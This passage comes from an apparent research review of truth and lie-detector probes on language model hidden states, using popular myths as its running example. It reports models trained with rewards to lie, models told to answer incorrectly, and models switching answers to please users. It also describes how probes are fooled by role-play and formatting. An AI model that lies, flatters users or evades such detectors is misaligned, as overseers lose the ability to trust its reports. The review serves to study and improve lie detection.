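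An earlier assertion can also affect how likely a model rates the claims that follow from it. When the researchers shifted the hidden states of supporting statements towards "false" in Llama 2 13B, the probability of the claims they supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. A model that has just read a myth might therefore also give higher truth scores to the myth's consequences, such as the claim that most brain injuries would do no harm.

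In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied how a relevant passage affects the truth direction. They told four small chat models to support or reject each statement, with and without the passage. For each statement in each condition, they subtracted the hidden state before the false answer from the hidden state before the true answer. They then measured the angle θ between the two resulting vectors.

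In the early layers, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. They came closer together in the middle layers, but never lined up completely, and in some cases they moved apart again later. For a probe trained without the passage, this angle determines how much of the difference between true and false is still visible:

visible separation = (length of the new vector) × cos θ

If the vector's length doesn't change and θ is 60°, the old probe measures half the separation that a probe trained on the new vector would measure, and at 90° it measures none.

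Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a contradicting passage turned the vector 13° more than a passage about another statement, and an agreeing passage turned it about 10° less. If a model has stored a myth as false, an article asserting the myth is a contradicting passage. An old truth probe may therefore be least reliable in the situation the tester wants to study.

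The prompt specified which answer to give, so the vector partly reflects the answer the model is about to produce, and these angles don't show that the passage changed whether the model represents the claim as true. The angles are still a good reason to test a probe on uncontroversial statements after the same kind of article, because if the probe no longer scores "Paris is in France" as true, its score for the myth is meaningless.

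### Instructions to lie

The most extreme change of speaker is to tell the model to be a liar. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to answer honestly, told them to assess each statement "incorrectly", or gave no instruction about honesty. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple factual statements was 97% with no such instruction and 10% when it was told to lie. On a more varied set of common claims, its accuracy fell from 76% to 30%.

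When told to lie, Mistral 7B was still right on 92% of the simple statements, so it mostly ignored the instruction. Llama 3.1 70B was right on 60%. Long and colleagues describe all the models as readily following the instruction, but these results don't quite support that.

A model that gives the wrong answer 90% of the time must be using information about the right one, because guessing would be right about half the time. It is harder to establish whether the truth score survives. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction, and the probes could predict the "True" or "False" the model was supposed to output. They conclude that the factual signal is preserved and that later layers reverse the answer.

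The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment can't establish it. Under an instruction to lie, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe trained only on those cases could be detecting the truth and reversing it, or detecting the planned answer. To tell which, the researchers would need to train a probe without the instruction and apply it unchanged to the lying model. If true statements still scored as true, the truth signal would have survived the instruction, but if the scores reversed, the probe would have been tracking the answer. Lie detectors need testing under role-play for the same reason.

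The instruction did change the hidden states considerably. Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to lie, the active features changed most between about layers 10 and 16. They changed very little when it was told to be honest, which suggests honesty is close to what the model does by default. Some features were active almost only under one instruction. These might represent lying, or just the word "dishonest" in the prompt.

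### Claims that are true only in a story

With fiction, nobody needs to name the speaker. "Smallville is located in Kansas" is true of Superman's home town in the stories but false of the real Kansas. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares how 16 open models represent such statements with how they represent true statements, false statements, and statements about things a program made up, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

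The hidden states for familiar fiction formed a group of their own. In the statements about cities, the average distance from true statements was 0.40 for false ones, 0.58 for the made-up ones and 2.28 for fiction. Unusual spelling probably isn't the whole explanation, because the distance for fiction was greatest in the city set, where the letter patterns of fictional statements were most like those of real ones.

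Dies and colleagues then changed the labels instead of the text, retraining the probe with all the fictional statements labelled as true. They report that this changed at most 8.2% of the probe's judgments (their own counts give 9.0%), in word definitions, one of three subject areas. Labelling the made-up, unfamiliar statements as true changed up to 40.6%. Fiction can therefore be reclassified as true without changing many other judgments, but the unfamiliar statements are so mixed in with real ones that reclassifying them also changes how the probe judges other statements.

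This is good evidence that models represent familiar fiction as a distinct kind of content, but weaker evidence that they represent a claim as true according to a particular story. To do the latter, a model would have to separate "Smallville is located in Kansas" from "Smallville is located in Virginia" while treating neither as a fact about the real world. Dies and colleagues had both kinds of statement, but used them only to change the labels and didn't report how well a probe could tell them apart.

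Myths are also harder for a model to recognize than fiction. It can identify a sentence as part of a story from the name "Smallville" alone, but "We use only 10% of our brains" is made up of ordinary words, and many of the people who wrote it believed it.

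## Reading a truth signal when the answer repeats the myth

A model that answers "about 10%" might still represent that answer as false. To test this, researchers train a truth probe on statements about other subjects and apply it to questions the model gets wrong. If the probe scores the correction above the myth, the hidden states contain information that the answer doesn't reflect. Much of the procedure comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), a study of three sizes of Llama 2. Those models are now old, but anyone running the test still has to make the same choices.

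### Choosing the statements

Researchers should train a probe on statements that the model almost certainly represents correctly, because otherwise a bad result could just mean that the model hasn't learned the facts. Marks and Tegmark used simple templates, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They drew the countries in the false statements in the same proportions as those in the true ones, so that a probe couldn't do well by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

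They also included negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". Without these, a probe might learn to detect words that often appear together, like "Paris" and "France", and would then score the negated statement as true too. This is a serious problem when studying myths. "10%" and "brain" appear together in a lot of text, so a probe that detected association would score the myth as true regardless of what the model had stored.

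Probability causes a similar problem. In the largest model, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability of its text was 0.95 for plain statements about what Spanish words mean and −0.89 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark therefore made a control set of 10,000 pieces of text that state no facts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, and trained a probe to tell these endings apart.

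That probe did well on the plain Spanish statements but worse than guessing on some sets where the true statements were improbable. The truth probes generally did much better, so they must have used something besides probability. But how probable a statement is as text differs from how widely it is believed, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

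### Choosing the layer and the token

Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide where to read the hidden state. They gave the model a few labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching one from a prompt about Toronto, and checked whether the model became more likely to answer "TRUE".

States at three places in the prompt made a difference. Those at the city's name probably encode which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer the model is about to give. The useful states are at the end of the statement, including its full stop, where the model has read the whole claim but hasn't yet reached the request for a verdict. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the researchers read layer 15 at the full stop. A tester who reads the end of the prompt instead may learn only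 that the model is about to answer "10%".

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that when a model writes its own answer, the truth signal is strongest at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral 7B's last token had an AUROC of 0.71, while one on the answer's own token reached 0.85. The best method using only output probabilities reached 0.75. So if a model writes three sentences repeating the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, the place to probe is "10%" rather than the end of the third sentence.

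### Fitting the probe and testing it on new topics

Logistic regression and difference-of-means can give quite different directions. For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers. A true statement adds 1 to the first number and a false one subtracts 1, while the topic adds either 3 or −3 to both numbers.

Difference-of-means gives (2, 0), which is how the hidden state changes when a false statement becomes true. Logistic regression gives weights proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels out the topic. It classifies every statement correctly, whereas a cutoff on the first number alone gets half of them wrong. But (2, 0) is the better choice for changing what the model treats as true, because it matches how the state changes with truth.

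With any method, the probe has to work on topics it wasn't trained on. In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were over 95% accurate on the Spanish words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later checked whether wording could explain this kind of transfer. A classifier trained only on the words of the city statements and their negations scored 0.50 on negated Spanish statements, the same as guessing, while the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99.

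Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the direction affected the model's verdicts. They added it to the hidden states at the end of false statements and measured

effect = (*D*(false, shifted) − *D*(false)) / (*D*(true) − *D*(false))

Here *D* is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". An effect of 1 means that the model labelled the shifted false statements as true with as much confidence as it labelled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, probes trained on the city statements and their negations had an effect of 0.85 with difference-of-means and 0.33 with logistic regression.

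The difference-of-means direction from the control set of likely text reached 0.70, although its probe was bad at classifying statements. Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain this. A direction that changes a model's verdict doesn't necessarily represent truth, so steering experiments need their own controls.

### Selecting the wrong answers

With a working probe, the test on myths has four steps:

1. Ask the questions and keep those where the model answers with the myth.
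2. Write the myth and its correction as statements of similar form and length.
3. Score both with a probe that has seen neither these myths nor their topics.
4. Count how often the correction scores higher.

The first step keeps only questions where the model repeated the myth, so the model's own accuracy on them is zero, and even a useless probe will seem to beat it. A probe that guesses will prefer the correction half the time, so the tester should look for a figure clearly above 50%. The tester should also report how often the probe is wrong about the questions that the model got right.

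In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models whether a conclusion followed from some premises. A 4-billion-parameter model got 82 of 1,200 questions wrong, and a probe got 52 of those (63.4%) right. But the probe was only 95.0% accurate overall, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 questions that the model had answered correctly. Someone who looked only at the model's errors would count the 52 gains but miss these losses.

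Researchers also need to check the model's output probabilities before concluding that the information is hidden. The smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions, while a probe had an AUROC of 0.96. But the model's raw score for "YES" minus its raw score for "NO" had an AUROC of 0.89. The model always favoured "YES", but more strongly when "YES" was correct. Moving the cutoff for this difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using hidden states.

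The probe's AUROC still exceeded that of the output scores by 0.076 in that model, but by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters. These were logic questions, and the results could differ for myths. Still, a tester should check whether the model is merely biased towards "yes" before looking for a truth signal in its middle layers.

### Why probes and answers disagree

A probe and an answer can disagree even when the model isn't hiding a truth it knows. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) divides these disagreements by how confident the probe and the answer each are. The numbers below are invented to show what each type would look like for the 10% claim, and the last row adds a case where the two agree.

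| Model's probability for the myth | Probe's score for the myth | Type | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | "Deception" | The model represents the myth as false and repeats it |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | Confabulation | The probe found no clear verdict |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | Heterogeneity | The probe does better on this question, and the answer may do better on others |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Agreement on an error | The myth may be stored as a fact, or the probe may track popularity |

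"Deception" is a misleading name, and Liu and colleagues say they don't mean that the models intend to deceive. A model that continues a text with its most likely next sentence would fit the definition if a probe confidently marked that sentence as false. A model that has stored a myth both as a common belief and as false, but repeats it anyway, should produce this pattern.

Liu and colleagues found few clear cases in which a probe was right and the model's answer was wrong. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two early base models, on three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate on average than the models' answers, but in most disagreements either the probe or the answer was uncertain. Much of the probes' advantage came from giving uncertain predictions where the models were confidently wrong. On two of the three sets, the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the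 reverse.

The third set, true and false claims written by crowdworkers, did have a significant number of "deception" cases. The probes also made many errors there. GPT-J's own answers were 50.4% accurate on these claims, about the same as guessing, so its confident answers may have depended more on the prompt than on the facts. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each set and think better ones probably exist.

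The comparison also favoured the probes, because they learned from labelled examples and the models didn't. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on such examples, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets. This doesn't make the information the probe found less real, but the probe's higher accuracy in the original comparison is weak evidence that something inside the model prevented it from answering correctly.

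The case in the table's last row is also a real possibility. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models to accept false claims. Probes could still detect most of the implanted claims, but couldn't distinguish the highly plausible ones from genuine knowledge. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) similarly suggests that a truth probe may follow what a model treats as true, even when the model is mistaken. A probe that gives a myth a high score therefore isn't necessarily faulty.

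### Correct answers that models rarely give

Two later studies found more evidence of correct answers in hidden states. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. Accuracy improved most where the model did not favor the right answer. It rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases, including on questions where the model usually repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one.

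This is encouraging because a model that nearly always repeats a popular myth would fall into that group. But the method can't help if none of the 30 answers is correct, which could easily happen with a dominant myth. The tester would then have to add the correction by hand.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did add the correct answer when the model hadn't produced it. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and measured knowledge as

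*K* = (correct–incorrect pairs where the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs)

*K* resembles AUROC, but for a single question. For example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. (BMW makes an engine called the B58.) Two correct answers and four wrong ones gave eight pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by how likely the model was to write them put three pairs in the right order, so *K* was 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer was true gave 5/8, and a probe ordered all eight pairs correctly.

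Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, *K* averaged 40% higher with the probe than with the best method based on output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A perfect ranking doesn't require a confident probe. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465 and "Volvo" only 0.080, just above "BMW Group" at 0.065. By Liu and colleagues' standard, these scores indicate uncertainty, or even that "Volvo" is probably wrong. The result shows that the hidden states help to rank the answers, but it doesn't show that the model has a firm view that it leaves out of its answer.

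These studies also mostly used ordinary facts. Gekhman and colleagues asked about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and Orgad and colleagues asked mostly about trivia, reasoning or language. Few people hold false beliefs about such facts, for example that BMW makes the Volvo B58. A model probably gets these questions wrong because the right answer is obscure. The correction to a famous myth may appear in thousands of documents, and the difficulty there is that the myth is even more common.

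A probe trained on ordinary facts may also not work on myths. Orgad and colleagues found that probes rarely did better than the model's output probabilities on new kinds of task, and that transfer worked mainly between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports better transfer between three sets of factual questions with nonlinear probes, after removing clues in the answers' wording. Recalling that a myth is false seems close to ordinary factual recall, but this needs to be tested.

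### Why TruthfulQA may be an exception

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison between myths and ordinary knowledge. The researchers chose among the possible answers to a question using the average difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers. The October 2026 version covers 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters.

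On three benchmarks of ordinary knowledge, this direction did worse than the models' own answers, but on TruthfulQA it did better in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 percentage points. It had no advantage in the other model, Qwen2.5-14B.

An earlier version of the study reported that the direction also outperformed the model's "own answer" on ordinary knowledge, so people may still cite it for the opposite conclusion. The comparison depends heavily on how researchers obtain that answer. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common methods. In cloze scoring, the prompt never lists the options together, and the model's answer is whichever option is most probable after the question. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter.

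The earlier version used cloze scoring, a poor measure of a model's knowledge about a myth because it gives higher scores to whatever people most often write. If the 41.3-point gap also comes from a comparison with cloze scoring, part of it might disappear when the model can compare the options.

Other studies have found the same exception. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested 11 models and found that probes far outperformed output-based measures on TruthfulQA but only tied with them on standard questions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looked at the half of the questions on which each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, the probe had a higher AUROC than the model's own confidence in every model, by a median of 0.18 for one kind of probe and 0.30 for another.

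A probe may be more useful for myths than for most facts. People usually write the correct answer to a factual question more often than a wrong one, so output probabilities already identify it well and a probe adds little. With a myth, the wrong answer can be the most likely text after a bare question, even if the model has learned which claims careful sources make. A probe could detect what the model has learned even when its answer repeats the myth.

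But TruthfulQA also gives probes unusually large room to improve on the models' answers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, the models got 39% of their confident answers wrong on TruthfulQA, compared with 12% to 26% on the other sets. Lin and colleagues filtered the TruthfulQA questions using GPT-3's answers, not a probe's, so any model that shares GPT-3's mistakes starts at a disadvantage when compared with its own probe.

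A probe's advantage over output measures may depend more on how confidently the model errs than on whether the error is a popular myth. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on financial questions. When a model gave the same answer eight times out of eight, a probe detected errors with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, while the best single output measure reached 0.55 to 0.63. The probe's advantage was largest for calculation errors, which have nothing to do with popular belief. A good test of whether popularity matters would match each myth with an unpopular falsehood that the model repeats just as confidently.

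### Whether the gap closes with size

The result for Qwen2.5-14B more likely means that the model's answers now match its truth signal than that the signal disappeared, because Cho and colleagues found that a probe still had an AUROC of 0.95 on TruthfulQA in this model. A more capable model may be better at recognizing when a question calls for a correction. It may also have been trained on more text correcting these myths, or on TruthfulQA itself.

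Villuri and colleagues saw something similar on their logic questions, where the probe's advantage nearly vanished as the models grew. In their smallest model, the direction that determined its answer captured only 75% of the separation the probe found, while in the 4-billion-parameter model it captured all of it. If the same thing happens with myths, a larger model would have no better truth signal than a smaller one, but would use more of it.

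But one model isn't enough to establish a trend. Qwen2.5-14B differs from most of the others in its training data as well as its size. Gekhman and colleagues still found a gap of 12.5% in Qwen3-32B, about the same as in a Llama model a quarter of its size. All these models are much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, whose hidden states outsiders generally can't read. The obvious next step is to test models of several sizes from one open family on myths that aren't in TruthfulQA.

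### Reading the answer without the question

Armstrong and colleagues also applied their method to the answers without the questions, and it kept 96% of its accuracy. The direction therefore hardly depends on the question, which is odd if it identifies correct answers.

This could be harmless, because many answers in TruthfulQA are complete claims, such as "We use only 10% of our brains", that a model can judge without seeing a question. The direction might track whether the claim is true, which is what a truth probe should do.

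The truth signal could also reflect how an answer is worded. Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier on six simple features of TruthfulQA's answers, including their length and how many negations and hedges they contained. Without any information about the facts, it was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also cite a small language model that reached 83% after training on the answers without the questions. A direction derived from TruthfulQA's answers could have picked up the same clues.

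A tester can tell these explanations apart by giving the same answer after different questions. "Ten percent" is wrong after "How much of our brains do we use?" but right after "How much of our brains do many people think we use?" A direction that depends only on the answer's wording would give it the same score both times, while one that tracks whether the answer is correct should give it a lower score after the first question.

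## Checking whether a probe measures truth or something that goes with it

A probe can do very well on a test without measuring truth. For example, it might detect popularity instead, labeling a statement "true" whenever most people believe it.

| Group | Example | Statements | Popularity detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and popular | Paris is in France | 45 | All right |
| False and unpopular | We use only 10% of our livers | 45 | All right |
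| True and unpopular | Lightning can strike the same place twice | 5 | All wrong |
| False and popular | We use only 10% of our brains | 5 | All wrong |

The popularity detector gets 90 of the 100 statements right, and its AUROC is also 0.90 if ties count as half. But it gets 0% on the ten statements where truth and popularity differ, and we can only tell from those ten whether it measures truth or popularity.

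The remedy is to put the same number of statements in all four groups and report accuracy for each group separately. The popularity detector then scores 50% overall. A probe that labels every statement "false" also scores 50%, but it gets both false groups right and both true groups wrong, so only the separate results distinguish it from the popularity detector.

A real probe may respond to truth and popularity at once. Suppose its average scores are 0.95 for true and popular statements (TP), 0.60 for false and popular ones (FP), 0.55 for true and unpopular ones (TU) and 0.10 for false and unpopular ones (FU). The effect of each property is then

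truth effect = ½[(TP − FP) + (TU − FU)] = ½(0.35 + 0.45) = 0.40

popularity effect = ½[(TP − TU) + (FP − FU)] = ½(0.40 + 0.50) = 0.45

If every statement received its group's average score, this probe would classify 95 of the original 100 correctly with a cutoff of 0.5, even though popularity affects its scores slightly more than truth does.

Five statements per group is far too few, because random guessing would get all five right about once in 32 tries. Even with 50 per group, a measured accuracy of 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. The tester also needs surveys to find out which statements are widely believed, since a famous myth may have few believers left.

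### Properties that match truth in the training set

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that truth probes are especially prone to detecting something that goes with truth instead of truth itself. Researchers can only label statements that they already know to be true or false. The true ones among these tend to be commonly believed and to appear in many textbooks, so a probe that detects either property will do well. Labels that repeat popular mistakes make this worse, just as they favoured the human simulator in the diamond story.

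They also trained probes on LLaMA 30B with statements about animals, cities, companies and similar subjects, then tested them on simple negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than guessing, so they had learned something that matched truth only in the training statements.

Later work has largely fixed this failure. *Truth is Universal* reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. According to the paper, a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with a signal that reverses under negation, and training on negated statements as well separates the two.

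Adding negated statements doesn't separate truth from popularity. People who believe that Paris is in France also reject the claim that it isn't, so truth and popularity still match. The training set needs statements that most people get wrong, such as famous myths. It is much harder to rule out the possibility that a probe tracks agreement with textbooks, because textbooks are usually right about famous myths. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that researchers can rule out every such property and still label their statements correctly.

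One way to avoid labels altogether is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced. It pairs each question with the answers "Yes" and "No" and looks for a probe whose two scores are confident and add up to one. Training minimizes

loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

Popularity fits this pattern as well as truth does, although the idea was that few other properties would. For "Do we use only 10% of our brains?", a truth probe gives *p*(yes) = 0 and *p*(no) = 1, and a popularity probe gives the reverse. Both have a loss of zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe for any property that divides the questions into two groups also has a loss of zero.

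The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive. The prompt also gave a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, described as an expert everyone agrees with. CCS and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. When the prompt described only Alice's general position, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the topic that position concerned.

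With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. The public's opinion of a myth usually isn't in the prompt, so it may be less prominent in the hidden states than Alice's opinion was. But training on labeled statements would easily rule out a probe that tracks Alice's opinions, since they were random, whereas it rules out one that tracks public opinion only if the training set includes statements that the public gets wrong.

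### Truth and the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the problem in a game where every answer is known. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report that bit if the user is an ally and the opposite bit if the user is a rival, so the true bit and the prescribed answer differ only for rivals.

A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't tell which of the two it is learning. Training it to detect the true bit uses exactly the same labels as training it to detect the prescribed answer, so both produce the same probe. With rivals, the labels are opposites. Reversing the labels turns every pair that the probe had ranked correctly into one that it ranks incorrectly, so

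AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. In the last layer, a probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit with rivals. An AUROC that low means the probe ranked nearly every pair in reverse, so its AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

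The remedy is to train the probe on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label. This raised the AUROC with rivals to 1.000, which shows that the hidden states still contained the true bit. The new probe also had about twice as many training examples, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

A probe that was perfectly accurate in conversations with allies could still fail with rivals. For one version of the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were both 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies, but their AUROCs with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986.

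The main limitation is that the prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe could have been reading a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore had the model work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation performed at chance up to layer 16 and perfectly from layer 24, so it probably wasn't just reading a copy. However, the models in this version lied to rivals only some of the time.

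The same argument applies to myths. Truth and popularity coincide for ordinary facts, which correspond to the allies, but are opposites for myths and their corrections, which correspond to the rivals. If a probe trained on ordinary facts has an AUROC of 0.2 for truth on a set of myths and corrections, it has an AUROC of 0.8 for popularity on that set.

There is good reason to train a second probe on data that includes some labelled myths and corrections, then test it on other myths, because this probe can't succeed by simply adding up signals for "popular" and "this is a subject with a well-known myth". Popular claims are true on ordinary subjects and false on subjects with a myth, and the reverse holds for unpopular claims, so no weighted sum of the two signals classifies all four groups correctly. The probe could still use a signal for "people have debunked this", but a model that represents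 that already has much of what the test is meant to detect.

### Lie detectors under role-play

Prescribed answers are also a problem in tests of lying, such as the experiments where Long and colleagues told models to answer incorrectly. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three chat models. The models gave half of them as a helpful assistant and half in one of 15 roles that reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from Harry Potter. The models wrote the false answers themselves, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues had supplied the false claims in the user's turn.

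The researchers defined a model's default belief as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They checked for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. They counted any answer that contradicts the default belief as a lie, even if it fits the role the model is playing.

The researchers tested eight earlier detectors, and most seemed to work when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But the model gave every false answer while playing a role and every true one as the assistant, so a detector could get a perfect score by recognizing the prompt. They therefore put both the true and the false answers after the same role prompt.

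They also built three tests in which the correct answer lacks something that usually goes with truth. In one, earlier examples make the false answer more likely. In another, a character in the prompt privately believes the falsehood. In the third, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction, such as "Give your answer in square brackets", and the wrong answer follows it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

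| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the role prompt | False answer more likely | Character believes the falsehood | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same kind of statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
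| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The AUROC of 0.07 in the last column means the probe nearly always gave the higher score to the wrong answer that followed the instruction. A probe trained on plain statements, much like the one Marks and Tegmark used, therefore seems to respond strongly to whether an answer does what the prompt asks.

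The bottom row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data includes questions where the system prompt demands a wrong answer, with both answers labelled by whether they are factually correct. This is very similar to training on both allies and rivals. The perfect scores on the last three tests aren't surprising, because the researchers designed the training data so that the probe would pass them. The score of 0.98 after the role prompt is better evidence that the probe measures truth, since the training data contained no such roles.

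There are probably other properties that nobody has tested. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.17 after the role prompt. Cooney (2026) introduced this probe in *Did you lie?* and reports that its performance dropped sharply on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

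Default belief is a sensible standard for lying, but it isn't the same as truth. If a model repeats the 10% claim whenever it answers as an assistant, the claim is its default belief, and by this standard the correction would count as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so default belief and truth agree throughout their data. Most people also reject a flat earth and phlogiston. A probe could therefore pass the role-play test by detecting what the assistant would normally say, and could pass much of it by detecting what most people believe.

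A test on myths should include some that the assistant repeats by default, because a probe for default belief and a probe for truth would give different results only on those. Such myths are harder to collect from strong models.

### Clues in the wording

Even a set with all four groups can fail if the true statements are written differently from the false ones, as in TruthfulQA's answers. Namjoo and colleagues examined the 790 pairs in the two-answer version and found that negation was the most useful clue for their six-feature classifier. Removing the count of negations lowered its accuracy from 68.9% to 62.5%, while removing any other single feature lowered it by less than one point.

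They acknowledge that this isn't simply a flaw in the writing, because the right answer to a question about a misconception is often some form of "no".

Their remedy is a procedure for removing the pairs that make the wording most informative. It works roughly like this:

1. Train the simple classifier on the wording of all the answers.
2. For each pair, measure how the correct answer differs from the false one on each feature. If the difference goes the same way as the average for the whole set, add it to the pair's score, weighted by how much the classifier relies on that feature.
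3. Remove the pair with the highest score and train the classifier again.
4. Stop when the classifier's AUROC reaches 0.53 or lower, then put back any pairs that don't push it above that limit.

The procedure might remove a pair with "Nothing happens" and "You get seven years of bad luck" early, because only the correct answer contains a negation. It kept 476 pairs and reduced the classifier's AUROC from 0.715 to 0.528. Repeating the TruthfulQA probe studies on these pairs would be an easy way to check how much their results depended on wording.

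The smaller set may still contain clues that the six features miss. Removing pairs could also leave an unusual selection of myths, since those whose corrections naturally begin with "no" are more likely to be removed. Another option is to add myths that contain a negation, such as "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", which can be corrected without one. If a probe scores the correction higher for both this kind of myth and the usual kind, it can't be relying on negation alone.

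### General and narrow truth directions

A model might represent myths as false even if a probe trained on ordinary facts fails on them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* gives good evidence that this can happen. The researchers built true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fictional worlds, and ethical judgments. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

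The researchers then tested the probes on answers that the model had changed to please a user. They asked science and maths questions without any context, then asked again with an invented biography of the user, for example that they had a mathematics PhD and believed the answer was A. They kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. The probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these cases, barely better than guessing. These probes also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, which made false statements the expected ones.

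A probe trained on all kinds of data together worked well on each kind. So a single direction could separate true from false even in the flattering answers, but training on ordinary truths alone hadn't produced it.

This could happen with myths. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 3 for popular statements and −3 for unpopular ones.

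| Statement | Hidden state | Probe trained on ordinary facts | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fact | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Ordinary falsehood | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| Correction of a myth | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |
| Myth | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |

The difference-of-means direction for ordinary facts and falsehoods is proportional to (1, 3), so the probe's score is the first number plus three times the second. This probe is right about all the ordinary statements and wrong about all the myths and corrections. If the training set instead has equally many statements from each of the four groups, the second number has the same average for true and false statements. The direction is then proportional to (1, 0), and the probe is right about every statement, although the hidden states are the same as before.

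The paper also shows directly that both general and narrow directions exist. The researchers trained a probe on all the data, then repeatedly removed the latest probe's direction from the hidden states and trained a new probe. The first five directions all worked across the different kinds of truth. After removing the shared directions, the researchers could still train a probe that worked well on one kind of truth and hardly better than chance on the rest.

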